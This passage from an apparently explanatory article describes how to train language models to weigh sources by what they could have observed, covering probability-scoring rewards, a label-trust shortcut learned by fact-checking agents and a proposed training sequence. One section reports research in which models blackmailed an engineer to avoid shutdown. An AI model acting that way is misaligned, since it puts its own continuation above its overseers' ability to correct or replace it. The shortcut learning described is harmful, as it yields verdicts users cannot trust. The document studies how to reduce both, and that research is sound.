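The models made better decisions after the rewards, but their choices no longer matched the probabilities. Similarly, an assistant that earned a point for each correct verdict could learn to say flatly that an explosion came first whenever Holm was at the gate. It would be wrong 31% of the time without warning the user that it might be.

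Scoring a stated probability avoids this:

**reward = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if there was an explosion and 0 if there wasn't. If the true probability is q and the model outputs p, its average reward is 1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p². This is highest when p equals q, so exaggerating lowers the average reward.

| Where Holm was | Stated probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
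| At the gate | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| At the gate | 1 | 0.69 |
| At home | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| At home | 0.69 | 0.60 |

A model that outputs 0.69 in both places therefore scores 0.60 instead of 0.84 when Holm was at home. In invented cases, a developer can replace the outcome with the calculated probability, so that luck doesn't affect the score.

The puzzle experiment also shows why fine-tuning should come first. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already tries and that sometimes succeeds. The experimenters gave rewards to groups of attempts at the same problem, and the model learned nothing from a group in which every attempt failed. When the right change of tool appeared in at most one of 232 relevant decisions in the original games, models did not learn it in any of 90 training runs. The rewards made the change even rarer, because the models kept winning with the key.

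A run had a 50% chance of learning the change when the expected number of groups containing a success was about 35, and a 90% chance when it was about 80. The largest of these models had 85 million parameters, so the figures won't carry over to an assistant, but the problem probably will. If a model never gives less weight to a guard who was absent, a reward can't strengthen that behavior.

### Trusting the label instead of the evidence

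A reward can also teach a model an unintended shortcut. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, found one in models that decide whether evidence supports a claim. Each piece of evidence carried a label for how much to trust its source. The researchers swapped the "high" and "low" labels without changing the text of the evidence, and counted how often a confident verdict changed.

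| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After | After, with swapped labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 15.0% | 14.7% |

The reward depended on the format of the answer, the verdict and the choice of evidence, not on trust. But in the training set, the evidence refuted every claim with a low-trust source, so a model could infer the verdict on those claims from the low-trust label alone. That may be why the larger model came to rely on the label, although the experimenters did not test this explanation.

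Stating the rule in the prompt raised the smaller trained model's rate from 8.9% to 20.0%, mostly because the model stopped reaching a verdict when labels were low. The same prompt had advised it to search further when it had only low-trust evidence. Extra rewards for responding suitably to trust and a reward for giving the same verdict under both sets of labels made no clear difference.

The most successful remedy was training on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with them swapped, and rewarding the same verdict both times. This doubled the number of practice answers. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it reduced verdict changes by 7% to 35% in four of six settings without reducing accuracy. The model still became less confident and asked for more evidence when labels were low. It also improved when the experimenters removed all the labels, a case not included in training.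 The remedy had no detectable effect in the 8-billion-parameter model, and it did not reduce complete reversals, from "supports" to "refutes" or back, in either model.

Su and colleagues wanted labels to affect a model's confidence and its searches but never its verdict. That makes sense for a label that somebody else attached and an attacker might change, but vantage should be able to change the verdict. If Holm's statement is the only evidence, moving him from the gate to his home should change the verdict from "probably an explosion" to "unknown". Training on both versions with the same verdict would teach the model to ignore where he was.

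A developer can still swap features that shouldn't matter, such as a newspaper's fame or an attached trust score, and require the same answer each time. When a swap changes what a source could have observed, the answer should change too.

### Teaching the reason for the rule

Examples show a model which answer is better without explaining why. A model trained on the matched pairs could learn that access matters, but it could also learn that guards who arrive before two o'clock are honest. Explaining the reason might help it learn the right lesson.

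Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found some support for this in ethics. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they studied how to stop models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, training on similar dilemmas reduced the behaviour that the test measured but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

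Training worked better when the responses included reasons. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a secondhand summary, gives a blackmail rate of 22% at first, 15% after training on good responses alone, and 3% when the responses included ethical reasoning. It also describes a small set of examples in which the assistant advised users who faced dilemmas of their own. Training on this set worked as well as training on a set nearly thirty times larger that imitated the test.

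Documents about a rule may also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents that discussed a Model Spec, which describes how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents had described different Specs.

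The results in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* are less encouraging. Training on documents about badly behaved AI made a model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared after the model learned to reason at length. Whether the documents described good or bad behaviour made little difference on more realistic chats and tasks.

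None of this work tested vantage. Methods that teach a model how to act, such as refusing blackmail, may not suit teaching it how to weigh evidence, such as discounting the account of a witness who wasn't there. A developer could test this at little expense by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same matched pairs, including explanations for only one copy, and comparing the two on unfamiliar kinds of source.

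### A training sequence

These results suggest an order of work for a team that wants to try. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. **Find the fault.** Run the matched pairs and their controls, and ask separately whether each source could have observed the event. A model that misreads the times needs different training from one that reads them correctly and believes the absent guard anyway.
2. **Set material aside.** Keep some whole categories out of training, such as every case where a language barrier kept the source from understanding, along with a set of real news articles. New names in familiar scenes would be too easy a test.
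3. **Explain the rule.** Write documents and sample conversations about why a source's position matters. In one, a user might ask how far to rely on a general's memoirs, and the assistant would explain which parts the general could have seen.
4. **Fine-tune on the pairs.** Give the calculated probability for both versions of each case. Include the controls from the start, so that trusting every witness or doubting every company never works as a general rule. Penalise changes that follow from copies, paragraph order or fame.
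5. **Hide the facts in longer documents.** Put the arrival time on one page and the quotation on another, leave out who copied whom, and include cases where the right answer is that nobody can tell what the source observed.
6. **Add reinforcement learning.** Let the model search, and score its stated probability with the squared-error reward. Start only when it already gives some good answers on most kinds of case.
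7. **Test again at the end.** Later training can erase what earlier training taught, so a good result after step 4 is not enough.

The team should mix ordinary material into the fine-tuning data. Slocum and colleagues added as many normal web pages as invented documents, because otherwise the model brought up its new belief in answers to unrelated questions. An assistant trained to use vantage could similarly start discussing witnesses when a user asks for a recipe.

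A team can keep computing costs low at first by trying the method on models as small as those Huang and colleagues used. Writing the text is also cheap. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for the 40,000 documents behind each false claim. Most of the money would probably go to paying people to check that each scene settles what the source could have observed.

### What to check afterwards

Training is most likely to fail by making the model more sceptical of every source. Suppose that before training a model gives 0.60 when Holm was at the gate and 0.52 when he was at home, and afterwards it gives 0.35 and 0.20. The gap has grown from 8 points to 15 and the home answer now matches its target of 0.20, but the gate answer is far below its target of 0.69, even though Holm was a good witness there. The team should therefore compare each answer with its own target and treat any fall in the gate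 answer as a loss.

It is harder to notice when a model defers to prestige, because famous sources often have good access. If most of the well-placed sources in training are officials and reporters from large newspapers, the model can score well by trusting officials and large newspapers, just as the fact-checking models could rely on a label that matched the answer. The training cases should include as many obscure witnesses who were present as famous commentators who were not. To test for the problem, the team can change a source's fame while keeping what it could have observed fixed, and check that the model's answer stays the same.

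If a judge gives points to answers that cite people who were there, a model may also start calling people "witnesses" when the article never says where they were. To check for this, the team can have readers compare a sample of these descriptions with the articles. The model might also give too much weight to any source that writes "I was at the gate", but the control cases already test for that.

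Finally, a model may do well on the invented cases but still treat real news as it did before. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, collected 6,709 profiles of news outlets, including details such as their owners, funding and failed fact-checks. These could help a team identify interested parties, but general information about publishers won't be enough to detect this problem because it can't show whether the person quoted in a particular story saw the event.

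A better test uses real articles published after the model's training ended. Annotators mark what each article reveals about its sources' access. The team then changes one of these details, for instance by moving a spokesperson's arrival from before an accident to after it, and asks the model what happened. If training has widened the gap from 8 points to 45 on invented cases but only from 5 to 6 on edited articles, the model has learned little beyond how to handle the invented cases. More cases of the same kind probably won't help, so the team should go back to step 5 and train on longer, messier documents.
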